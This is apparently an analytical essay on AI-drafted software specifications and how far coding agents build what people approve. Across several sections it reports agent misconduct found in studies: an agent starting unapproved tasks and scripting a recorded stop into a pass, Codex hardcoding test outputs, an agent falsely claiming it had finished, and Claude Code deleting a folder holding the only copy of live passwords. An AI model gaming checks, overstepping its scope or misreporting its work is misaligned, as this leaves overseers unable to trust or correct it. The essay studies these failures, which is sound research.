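A draft can be useful even to someone who reads it badly. Five of the interviewees said an agent's spec had exposed gaps in their own intentions. One described "forcing" agents to write a spec, which he then read, as a way to have a productive conversation about what he was trying to achieve. The craft shop's owner might have no view on whether customers can edit their reviews until she reads a criterion that allows it.

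This benefit did not depend on reading the specs in full. Only one of the five reviewed them completely, while three read them partially and one left the review mainly to other agents. A single surprising sentence may be enough to make someone think about a decision she had not made.

The error model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the client already has a wish about each of the 40 decisions. Where she has not yet formed a wish, the draft works more like a sample page than a set of statements to mark right or wrong. This only helps with subjects the draft includes, so a spec that omits recalled products will not prompt her to think about them.

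There is also a risk that the client will adopt the draft's choices as her own. In Dratsch's experiment, each image had a correct rating, and a wrong suggestion still led most of the radiologists away from it. A client with no settled opinion has less basis for resisting a suggestion. If she approves a draft that specifies newest-first order, she may have discovered a preference or merely accepted the model's default, and neither she nor anyone else can easily tell which.

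### Whether the acceptance criteria are enough

Reading only part of a spec may be a reasonable use of attention. One tool maker argued that some parts matter more than others, because the problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance criteria record what the client wants, while much of the rest is there for the agent. A person who reads only those three parts skips a lot of text, but perhaps little that she could usefully judge.

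The interviews offer some support for this. Eleven participants set or checked the acceptance criteria, or defined or reviewed the tests, and only two described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The pattern also holds among the seven who read specs only in part. Two had worked on the criteria or tests, and neither complained about verification, whereas three of the remaining five did.

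These numbers are very small, and they count people who complained rather than measure whether the software worked. Someone may feel confident only because they approved a list of criteria. Agarwal and colleagues say they cannot show that these practices prevented defects, but they still recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents produce everything else. They also recommend that tools put the statements about desired behaviour first and show revisions to the criteria as a list of changes.

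Showing readers the changes might help by giving them something specific to inspect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected lists of changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action, such as running destructive commands, without close review. The survey can't establish that inspecting changes made developers more careful, since those who were already careful may be more likely to inspect changes.

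The advice to concentrate on acceptance criteria works better for catching wrong criteria than missing ones. An owner has a fair chance of objecting to a criterion that allows anyone to post a review, but if no criterion covers who can post, she can read the whole list attentively and still approve it. The list may also be long, as Böckeler found with Kiro.

No study appears to have compared the defects missed by human-written acceptance criteria, AI-drafted criteria that people reviewed, and AI-drafted criteria that nobody reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues propose this comparison for future research. It would be the first direct test of premise 3 in software and would replace the catch rates borrowed from medicine. Researchers could plant wrong statements in the drafts fairly easily. Omissions would be harder to study, because they would need a full account of what each client wanted before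 she saw the draft, and part of the dispute is whether such an account can exist.

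## Checking a draft with targeted questions, solvers and other models

Someone who would only skim a spec may still answer one short question about it carefully. This suggests a better version of premise 3, in which nobody has to read the whole draft. Software looks for the points where the client's answer would change the result, the client answers questions about those, and automated reasoning or other AI models check the rest.

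### Asking about inputs on which programs differ

The idea is older than spec-driven development. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a research tool that narrows down what a user means by asking her about test cases. For the request to remove duplicates from a list, it would work like this:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs and a batch of tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output.
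2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
3. It picks the test that comes closest to dividing the programs in half, and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
4. It discards the programs that conflict with her answer, then asks about another test or stops.
5. The user receives the surviving programs, along with the tests she approved.

TiCoder scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group of programs by the size of the larger. Suppose that for the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, six of ten programs return 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other four return 1, 3, 4. A test that proposes 1, 3, 4 as the output scores 4/6, or about 0.67, and the user's answer to it shows which reading they meant. A test on the list 1, 2, 3 scores 0 because nothing repeats and all ten programs agree, so there is no reason to ask the user about it.

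Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this on 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. Each did three short Python tasks, picking the one correct program out of five that GPT-3.5 had supposedly written. Without TiCoder, they were right 40% of the time. When they first answered TiCoder's two yes-or-no questions about tests, they were right 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. They were also slightly faster, though that could be due to chance.

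This is early work on beginners' exercises, and the researchers chose tests that would always eliminate at least one faulty program, whereas a real tool has to find such tests itself.

In a third version of the experiment, the programmers had to supply the correct output themselves, and their success rate was 64%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have objected if the model had proposed 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential to let users skip a question.

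Larger trials used the reference solution to answer the questions, as a perfect user would. On one set of exercises, GPT-4's first-choice program was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one question about a well-chosen test, and 84% after five such questions.

TiCoder can detect an ambiguity only if the candidate programs disagree. If all ten programs keep one copy of each number, no test can distinguish them, and TiCoder never asks a user who meant the other reading. Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, points out that generating many complete programs becomes expensive for large tasks, and considers how to choose questions an open problem. A later method, *CONTRA* (2026), generates candidate questions, keeps those whose answers would change the program's behavior, and asks them within a fixed budget.

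### Asking before a larger job

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested clarifying questions on more realistic work. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, for which each client had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and can ask any number of questions before it starts building, but it gets no help after that. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test.

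| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna closed 62% of the gap between the incomplete request and the complete requirements by asking questions, and GLM-5.3 Flash closed 52%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

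Some of this improvement probably comes simply from asking how the software will be run. The agents had instructions to ask the client about this and about what inputs and outputs to expect. The tests run the software in a fixed way, so an agent that never asked could build something sensible and still fail them.

The client was also unusually helpful. A language model with the complete requirements played the client, and a second model checked each reply for accuracy. Such a client never forgets a requirement or changes its mind. Li and colleagues also left out design work that they could not test objectively, the kind of work that clients are most likely to need to see before they can judge it. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the exchange. Clients may have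 formed some of these requirements while the work was under way, although the timestamps can't confirm this.

### Translating requirements into logic

Kiro's requirements analysis asks the user questions about the spec, so it can run before any code exists. Amazon released it on 12 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS Kiro accelerates software development by proving code correctness* (2026). Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes three stages of the analysis.

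First, a language model rewrites vague criteria to make them testable. In Amazon's example, a rental property platform has five criteria for deleting a property. One requires the system to remove the record, and another requires it to keep the record for audits. The model resolves this conflict by having the system hide the record from users but not from administrators. It also adds three criteria, including one that prevents deletion if the property has active leases.

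That rule is sensible, but it is a guess about business policy, and some owners might prefer the system to end the leases. The analysis is meant to find such guesses, but because it rewrites the draft automatically, it can also add new ones.

In the second stage, the model translates each criterion into formal logic several times, and software groups the translations that are logically equivalent. If nearly all of them agree, Kiro accepts the majority version. If they vary widely, it rejects the translation, and someone has to reword the criterion. If they fall into a few clear groups, it asks the user which meaning was intended, for example whether "remove the record" means erasing it or only hiding it.

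Kiro measures the disagreement as semantic entropy. The usual formula is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of translations in group *i*. If six of ten translations erase the record and four hide it, *H* is about 0.97. If all ten erase it, *H* is 0 and Kiro does not prompt for clarification. Like TiCoder, this method finds an ambiguity only when the model interprets it inconsistently. If all ten translations are identical, the model's interpretation is consistent but may still differ from the client's.

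The third stage uses a solver, a program that works out whether any situation can satisfy a set of logical statements. Take the two craft shop rules from earlier, one allowing customers to edit their reviews at any time and one forbidding changes to published reviews. Let *E* mean that a customer asks to edit a review, *P* that the review is published, and *A* that the system makes the edit. The rules become:

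- Rule 1: *E* → *A*
- Rule 2: *P* → not *A*

The analysis also checks whether two rules can apply at once and require opposite results. If the solver checked only whether both review rules can ever hold together, it would find no problem, because they are compatible whenever nobody tries to edit a published review.

| Customer asks to edit | Review is published | Rule 1 requires | Rule 2 requires | Finding |
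|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Edit | No edit | Conflict |
| Yes | No | Edit | Nothing | None |
| No | Yes | Nothing | No edit | None |
| No | No | Nothing | Nothing | No rule applies |

Kiro turns each finding into a question with two options, the first of which always keeps the requirement as it is, while the second changes it in a specific way. For the conflict, Kiro could offer to keep editing open to everyone or to limit it to unpublished reviews. The owner can settle that in a few seconds without seeing any logic. For the last row, she only has to confirm that the system doesn't need to do anything.

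A careful reader would spot this conflict too. The solver is more useful when a contradiction depends on several rules at once. In Amazon's order-processing example, a customer resubmits a cancelled and refunded order. If the item is in stock, one rule requires the system to fulfil the order and another forbids it. If the item is out of stock, a different pair of rules conflicts over whether to backorder it. People easily miss such cases when they read a spec one sentence at a time.

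### A requirement that nobody wrote

The solver cannot detect that the owner wants reviews only from verified buyers. Its model of the two rules contains only *E*, *P* and *A*, none of which represents a purchase, so no combination it checks can show that a purchase matters.

Amazon calls a specification complete if it defines the system's behaviour for every combination of inputs. But the solver can check only the inputs in its model, so a spec can pass this test and still allow results the client would reject.

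The language model could fill the gap before the solver runs, just as it added the rule about active leases. The analysis also generates sample behaviours that the spec permits, which might include a visitor reviewing a mug she never bought. But it usually generates far too many to show, so Kiro has another language model select the ones that seem surprising given the feature's purpose. Many websites accept reviews from anyone, so that model may well classify this sample as normal and leave it out. So the owner is least likely to be asked about the requirements on which she differs from most clients.

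Unwritten knowledge also causes false alarms. Nobody writes down that a customer can't cancel an order before submitting it, because everyone knows that. Without that fact, though, the solver may report a conflict that could never occur. Amazon calls such knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements. Kiro tries to supply it by asking a language model several times for background facts and keeping those that come up often.

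The user can also let an AI critic answer the questions for her. This removes the human decision that the questions were designed to get, even though Amazon itself says that only the user knows what she meant. If the critic decides that customers may edit published reviews, it resolves the contradiction with a clear rule that the user never chose.

### What a few good questions could save

The earlier error model can show how much targeted questions might help. It has 24 drafted statements, of which 4.8 are wrong, and 1.2 wrong defaults outside the draft. Suppose a tool asks her eight questions that cover 4 of the 4.8 written errors, and she answers 90% of them correctly. This removes 3.6 of the 6 total errors and leaves 2.4.

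At 15 seconds per question, this takes her two minutes. Reading all 24 statements at 30 seconds each would take twelve minutes. The 15-second figure comes from Built In's article *How Neurosymbolic AI Keeps AI Coding Agents Honest*, which promotes Kiro's analysis from Amazon's perspective and calls the questions "15-second clarifications". The other numbers are assumptions.

| What the owner does | Her time | Errors left |
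|---|---|---|
| Approves the draft unread | None | 6 |
| Reads everything, catches 30% of written errors | 12 minutes | 4.56 |
| Reads everything, catches 75% | 12 minutes | 2.4 |
| Answers eight questions chosen at random | 2 minutes | 4.56 |
| Answers eight well-chosen questions | 2 minutes | 2.4 |
| Lets a critic with the drafter's guesses answer | None | 6 |

The number of errors left is 6 × (1 − *s* × *q* × *a*), where *s* is again the share of open decisions that the draft states, *q* is the share of written errors that the questions cover, and *a* is the accuracy of the answers. The product *q* × *a* replaces the catch rate. Eight random questions would cover a third of the 24 statements, and so a third of the errors on average. Even random questions do as well as reading the whole draft at a catch rate of 30%, in a sixth of the time.

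These totals are slightly too favourable, because a wrong answer can also make a correct statement wrong. If the owner makes the same share of mistakes on correct statements, the eight well-chosen questions leave 2.8 errors and the random ones leave 5.2.

The argument depends mostly on *q*. Half of the well-chosen questions have to land on a wrong statement, although only a fifth of the statements in the draft are wrong. A tool can manage that for contradictions and for sentences with two obvious readings. It has much less to go on when the AI has confidently written down an ordinary preference that this client doesn't share. Amazon's account of requirements analysis includes no figures for how many errors its questions cover, so covering 4 out of 4.8 errors is only a target.

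### Why a second model may miss the same gap

Some practitioners have another AI model review the draft instead of checking it themselves. Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that such a review can be circular. Without an independent statement of what the client wants, the reviewer can only compare the work with its own expectations, which may be much the same as the drafter's.

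Zietsman tested this on code with planted bugs. Each of three experiments used five short functions with one bug apiece, and a model reviewed each function five times without a specification. Claude found all the textbook bugs in every run, including an error in the leap-year rule. It did less well when the code looked normal but broke a convention of a particular profession. In all five reviews of an interest-rate function, it missed that the code used the wrong interpolation method and flagged an assumption about sorting instead.

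The third experiment used four models from three families. One function handled hospital diagnosis codes and ignored a rule that the external cause of an injury cannot be the principal diagnosis. The models missed this in all 20 reviews. Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, which should be 30 and 45 minutes respectively. Gemini caught this every time, but Claude and GPT-5.4 never did, and Claude's reviews asserted that the swapped figures were the official rule.

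Prewritten tests caught all 15 bugs, but their author knew where the bugs were. The experiments were tiny and used bugs chosen to support a hypothesis, and Zietsman describes the results as directional. They concern code rather than specs, but a spec reviewer is in a similar position. The craft shop's rule about verified buyers is even more obscure than the hospital-coding rule, because it has never been published.

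A larger experiment found that having a different model review a draft helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

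In the mixed pair, the original model missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors (150 × 94/150 × 86/150), but both missed 65. Some errors may be hard for any reviewer, but whatever the reason, a second review adds less than its individual score suggests. All the reviewers found missing functionality in only 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 35% to 58% for factual errors. These rates are approximate because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors.

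More capable models may not solve this. Song cites Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

The model put the newest reviews first in its draft because that order is common on websites, and a reviewer trained on much the same text will also treat it as normal. Ten runs of that reviewer all draw on the same expectations. In the error model, a reviewer with exactly the same assumptions as the drafter catches none of the wrong guesses, however long it runs. A model with different training might propose putting the most helpful reviews first. That disagreement reveals a decision the owner can make, but the second model has no information about her preference either.

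*Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that shows such disagreements to a human reviewer. Four models write acceptance criteria for the same user story, and the reviewer compares them side by side, edits them and submits a final version. Abbasi and colleagues report no results on accuracy. The reviewer makes the final decision but has as many as four drafts to read instead of one.

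### Giving the reviewer something to compare

The AI reviewers that did little better than chance at detecting omissions in clinical notes were much better at detecting added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues measured how often a reviewer scored a faulty note lower than a sound version of the same note, which guessing would achieve half the time. The eight reviewer designs they tested did so for 79% to 94% of notes with added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of notes with a fact removed.

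Telling the reviewer to look for missing information didn't help much, and neither did averaging eight answers or having software optimise the prompt. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an omission leaves no text to point at. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then checked the note for each one. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. It worked only with a generous allowance for reasoning, which the eight simpler designs did not have.

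This method needs a record of what the client has said, such as her original request, the chat and the minutes of meetings. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI judge flagged a faulty answer once it could also see the three source passages behind it. A reviewer that went through Farchi's written conditions one by one could have noticed that ChatGPT had dropped the rule about who owns the paying account. It could not have recovered what the analysts at Fincons knew but never wrote down.

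### An AI reviewer at every stage

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined what happens when such checks become routine. They studied nine of their own features in seven projects, ranging from a Fortran program to technical books. Claude Code did the work in stages. At each stage, a separate AI reviewer checked the new document against a fixed list of defects, and the user had to approve the document before the next stage began.

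The reviewer's reports survive for four of the projects and cover 20 documents. In 15 of these, including all four specs, the first review reported at least one blocking problem, meaning one that the agent had to fix before handing over the document. Common problems reported were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on someone's opinion. The reviewer also found specs that failed to cover a decision the user had already approved, which it could detect because it had the earlier document for comparison.

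Nobody checked whether the problems were real, and the study has no comparison group. Only 5 of the reviewer's 111 reports listed no problems, although its instructions described a clean report as the usual outcome. The reviewer may have been finding serious faults or may have been inclined to find something. It was also less independent than intended, because the main agent added its own text to 39 of 81 recorded requests to the reviewer, including claims that it had fixed earlier problems.

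The main agent also had to check for changes to files that the current tasks did not list, and to stop work if it found any. It flagged 11 of 247 checks and stopped work four times. Cloud-storage software caused three of those stops by altering files in the background, and a syntax check that a coding agent ran on its own initiative caused the fourth.

In one of the book projects, the main agent misread a reply from the authors as permission to replace a chapter's figures, and added four tasks to do it. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved them. Within two minutes, the agent edited the tasks and started them without asking. The authors saw the result and ordered it reversed. The reversal triggered a file check, and the agent recorded a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change the stop to a pass, but the script edited the wrong row. Four minutes after the first check, the agent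 was checking the next piece of work.

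## Whether agents build what the approved specification says

The agent in Abdo and Brom's book project added tasks and started them before anyone had approved them. Premise 4 of the cheap-closure argument is that agents build what the person approved, and the error model has taken this for granted so far. If an agent departs from a share *d* of the written decisions, even a flawless spec of all 40 of the craft shop owner's decisions leaves 40 × *d* errors. That is 2 errors at 5% and 6 at 15%, as many as she had in the original example with no spec. (The same slips would also spoil 1.5 of the ten decisions in her bare request, so the spec would still help a little.)

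### Features that work alone and fail together

*SpecBench*, which the company Weco AI published in May 2026, tests whether agents follow a spec when they build a program from scratch. Each of its 30 tasks comes with a specification and visible tests that each check one feature, which the agent can run as it works. The researchers then run tests hidden from the agent that combine the same features. The tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

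One task is to build a database. The visible tests check separately that it can select rows, join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might require all four in a single query. Agents often wrote separate code for each command. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. The benchmark's main measure is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, so this database had a gap of 65 percentage points.

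The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models, and nearly all of them passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between their scores on the visible and held-out tests grew by about 28 points (27 in the paper's main text) for every tenfold increase in code size. That figure describes bad runs rather than typical ones, because it tracks the gap that only the worst tenth exceeded. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, as some small programs had features that interacted awkwardly and some large ones divided neatly into parts.

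Some growth is expected, because *n* features form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Going from ten features to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950, so a test suite with one test per feature grows tenfold while the number of untested pairs grows more than a hundredfold.

The held-out tests added no requirements. The specification already required the features to work together and included a warning that people would use the software that way, and a reference program passed both sets of tests. The programs that failed the held-out tests therefore lay outside S, the set of results that meet the spec. They did pass the visible tests, which a larger set of programs can pass. A fuller specification alone would not have prevented these failures, because the existing one already covered the behaviour that went wrong.

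Deliberate cheating was rare, so the researchers' term for the whole gap, "reward hacking", is too broad. In one extreme case, Codex was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the software that chose between attempts kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

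Most failures looked more like the database case, where the agent may have been unable to build a coherent whole. Either way, the client gets something she did not approve, but the remedy differs. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the average database gap fell from 35 points to 9, while the compiler gap rose by 25 points. More tests seem to help an agent that can do the work but had no reason to, and may not help one that finds the work too hard.

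Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's models would probably do better. But greater ability doesn't necessarily reduce deliberate cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, reward hacking on five other sets of tasks generally increased from one model release to the next.

Human supervision narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision with an established suite of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for unsupervised agents. In most of its failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program, such as one that passed three values to a function that takes two. Nobody had noticed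 this problem because the established suite contained only valid programs.

### Requirements that the agent had in front of it

A working program is an even more complete specification. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two coding agents at Microsoft a running data table and asked them to rebuild it in a different web framework. The written task also required a reusable library, meaning a set of parts that other programs could use, and ruled out a single demonstration page.

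Without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of 222 tests. In 12 further runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed. They ran them in 11 of those runs and passed 221 or 222 tests each time. But in seven of the 11, features such as sorting worked only on the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. Where an unused version existed, Ma and colleagues disabled it, and the score did not change. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library and reported that it had completed the table.

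This was one task with two agents, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The requirement for a library was stated, but the tests ran on the demonstration page, so they could not detect whether the agent had met it.

In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer and broader study, ten coding agents built 73 features in stages. Each stage came with a requirements document, acceptance criteria and the exact names and error messages to use. The agents received one stage at a time and never learned whether they had passed the hidden tests. They passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the features worked as a whole at the end. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, passed 83.6% of first stages and got 49.3% of features working as a whole. In 94.9% of cases, agents that failed a stage never noticed the error in the stages that followed.

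The researchers then looked at stages where the agent had tested every acceptance criterion and passed its own tests, yet failed the hidden ones. In a random sample of 60, the first expectation that the agent missed was:

- stated outright in a specification in 34 cases
- a consequence of the specifications in 12
- something the agent could have inferred from the existing code in 14

So the specifications had covered the point in 46 of the 60, about three-quarters. Ordinary specifications would probably have more omissions, because Wang and colleagues had removed tasks whose tests required unspecified behaviour. Longer specifications did not obviously help. Among later stages with no earlier failure, agents passed the tests of new behaviour 75.0% of the time when the specifications so far totalled 1,500 to 3,000 words, and 68.6% of the time when they totalled 8,000 or more. However, the longer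 specifications may have described harder features.

### What a few sentences about scope can do

Agents respond to some written instructions, and the best evidence for this comes from instructions about what to leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless requests that might lead an agent to do more than the user asked. In one, a user wanted a folder tidied, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in it: two junk files, some project files, and the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

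For a pilot experiment, the researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a passage on what the user had authorised and what was out of scope. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never acted outside the request when the passage was included, but did so in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) when it was left out. Leaving it out also raised the rate for two other models, from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%.

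Qu and colleagues treat this as a warning for people who design benchmarks, because a prompt that states the limits does not test whether an agent can work them out. For someone writing a spec, it is encouraging that a few sentences closed a real gap. Such a passage can even cover cases that nobody foresaw. If the owner of the craft shop limits the agent to the review page, she doesn't have to list every file it should not touch.

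The benefit may be much smaller in general. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand. In a larger set of 500, which also varied the wording, files and temptations, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limit and 11.8% with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of tool mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask the user before continuing.

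### Meeting every constraint at once

A spec usually contains many instructions, and an agent that follows most of them can still fail to deliver what the client approved. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 358 tasks from real software projects. An AI added about eight constraints to each task, based on what developers ask of agents in practice, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, changing files in one folder only, or reporting which commands they ran. Five engineers checked a sample and judged 94% of the constraints feasible and 96% realistic.

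The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding tool called Cline, met 70.1% of the single constraints. It passed the full checklist in 19.0% of tasks. The checklist also covered relations such as the order of two steps. If the system had met each of eight constraints independently with a probability of 0.701, it would have met all eight about 6% of the time (0.701⁸). The higher actual figure suggests that failures clustered in some tasks.

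By the same arithmetic, an agent that met each of Kiro's 16 acceptance criteria for a small bug 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 16 only 44% of the time.

The 19.0% figure is a harsh measure, however. A forgotten line in the final report counts as much as a change that breaks other people's software. A task also fails if the agent correctly breaks a less important constraint to satisfy a more important one. Most of the constraints concern how the agent works rather than what the software does, so the results do not directly measure the share of acceptance criteria that agents break.

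Across 14 other combinations of model and tool, agents met 66.6% of constraints on which parts of the code to change, 50.1% of those on how to carry out the work and 41.0% of those on what to report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that limits on what to change are easier to meet because an agent can often obey them by being cautious. The pilot by Qu and colleagues fits this pattern, as do Abdo and Brom's scope checks, which seldom found undeclared changes. A client can therefore rely more on an agent to obey "change nothing else" than "test this before you change that".

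An AI classifier attributed 38.2% of the failures to constraints the agent apparently did not notice, 21.9% to ones it treated as less important, and 5.2% to a lack of ability. These labels are guesses from the record of each run. If they are roughly right, agents miss items in long documents much as people do, and reminders or automatic checks may help more than better wording.

### Implementation drift and spec decay

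Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said their code and specs had diverged. The researchers distinguish implementation drift, in which the agent departs from the spec while building, from spec decay, in which the code changes but nobody updates the spec.

Their example is a website that signs users out after a period of time. Suppose the spec gives 30 minutes and the code allows 60. If the agent wrote 60 by mistake, that is implementation drift, and the code needs correcting. If the team later decided that 60 was better and changed only the code, that is spec decay, and the spec needs correcting. Both cases leave the same spec and the same code, so a program that compares the two can find the mismatch but cannot determine which one to change.

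| Spec | Code | What the client wants now | Problem | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | Implementation drift | The code |
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | Spec decay | The spec |
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | A wrong spec that the agent followed | Both |

When the agent first builds the software, only drift counts against premise 4. Decay matters later, if the team keeps the spec and gives it to an agent again. An agent that follows the outdated spec can then do harm by restoring the old 30-minute limit. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex in which the agents had instruction files that no longer matched the code. Unless someone corrected them, the agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

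Specs that include implementation detail probably go out of date faster, because programmers often rename classes or change library versions without changing what the software does. Urgent repairs can also leave specs out of date, and one practitioner said there was no time to update a spec during an emergency. Some teams schedule agents to look for mismatches between spec and code, but these checks are unreliable. One tool maker said that a verification command worked only about half the time.

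### One misunderstanding in the spec, the code and the tests

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect because the code matches the spec. Agarwal and colleagues saw this risk in having one agent write everything. The craft shop's owner might ask for the site to sign customers out after half an hour, but skim past a draft that gives 60 minutes. The agent would then build the 60-minute limit and write a test that confirms it.

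*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an agent copying a mistake from its source material. Agents were rebuilding existing apps from recorded evidence of how the apps looked and behaved. One app had an animated counter, and the screenshot caught it partway, at "104+". The agent put "104+" on the page as fixed text instead of building a counter.

The error can also start in the code, if the agent misreads a correct spec and then writes tests that match its misreading. This would explain why passing the agent's own tests was a weak sign of correct code in Wang and colleagues' study. The hidden tests of new behaviour passed in 52.7% of the stages where the agent's last test run passed, and in 45.2% of those where it failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) similarly found that 59% of the misses in ten models' first attempts came after local tests had passed.

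If another agent writes tests from the approved spec without seeing the code, those tests can catch where the code departs from it. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), tests based on the specification caught all 30 planted faults, while tests written without it caught 18. On some code from real libraries, the tests written without a spec also rejected most of the correct programs, because the model had guessed how the code should handle unstated cases.

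But tests based on the approved spec would contain the same 60-minute limit. To catch that mistake, someone has to write a test from what the owner wants, preferably without having read the draft. Such a test might sign a customer in, wait 31 minutes and check that the site has signed her out. It would fail on the finished site, and the owner would have to decide which limit was right. A second AI could write the test from the owner's original request, though it might make the same guesses as the first about anything the owner left vague.

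AI-written tests also have faults. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested how well four coding agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, could write checks from specifications in ordinary language. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Some checks missed violations, and others rejected good work because they required more than the specification did.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools turn acceptance criteria into tests that the agent must pass, and keep spec writing, coding and review in separate sessions. The results from *SpecBench* and from Ma and colleagues suggest also hiding some of the tests from the coding agent, especially those that combine several features. Hiding the test files may not be enough, because *Rebuild Dossier* found that an agent could run a hidden test repeatedly and read the expected text in its error messages.

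To test independently, the owner of the craft shop has to restate some of her requirements in her own words. She could do this only for the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage, such as who can post a review, rather than for all 40. But she would still be doing part of the work that AI drafting was supposed to save her, and she can test only the requirements she remembers.

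## What studies show about results and costs

The owner of the craft shop might not mind writing a few tests herself if spec-driven development gave her better software, or the same software sooner. Promoters of the practice claim both. A web page from the consultancy EY, *Will AI Specification-Driven Development Redefine Software Design?*, advertises cuts of up to 50% in delivery times and 40% in defects. The research so far consists of a few small experiments, some comparisons between existing projects, and case reports mostly from people who worked on the projects.

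### The same features with and without a spec

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) is the most direct test. AI agents carried out 32 feature requests for five open-source projects, each in four ways, for a total of 128 runs. In half of the runs, the agent started coding straight from the request. In the other half, it first followed Spec Kit's process and wrote a spec, a plan and a task list. Half of each group also had automatic checks, which searched the project for relevant code before each stage and afterwards confirmed, for example, that the files named in the plan existed. Claude Opus 4.6, which had not written any of the code, scored the results from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability.

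| How the agent worked | Automatic checks | Average score | Minutes per completed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to code | No | 3.46 | 14.4 |
| Straight to code | Yes | 3.50 | 15.5 |
| Documents first | No | 3.51 | 24.0 |
| Documents first | Yes | 3.66 | 37.2 |

The average score from the AI judge was 0.05 higher with the documents, but it rose in three of the projects and fell in the other two, so the documents may have had no real effect. Adding the checks to the documented runs raised the score by a further 0.15, which was statistically significant, but human judges did not share the AI's preference. In a blind comparison of six pairs of results, 33 of the 60 votes were ties, 19 favoured the version without the checks, and 8 favoured the version with them. The 0.05 increase in the AI judge's scores is therefore weak evidence that the documents helped.

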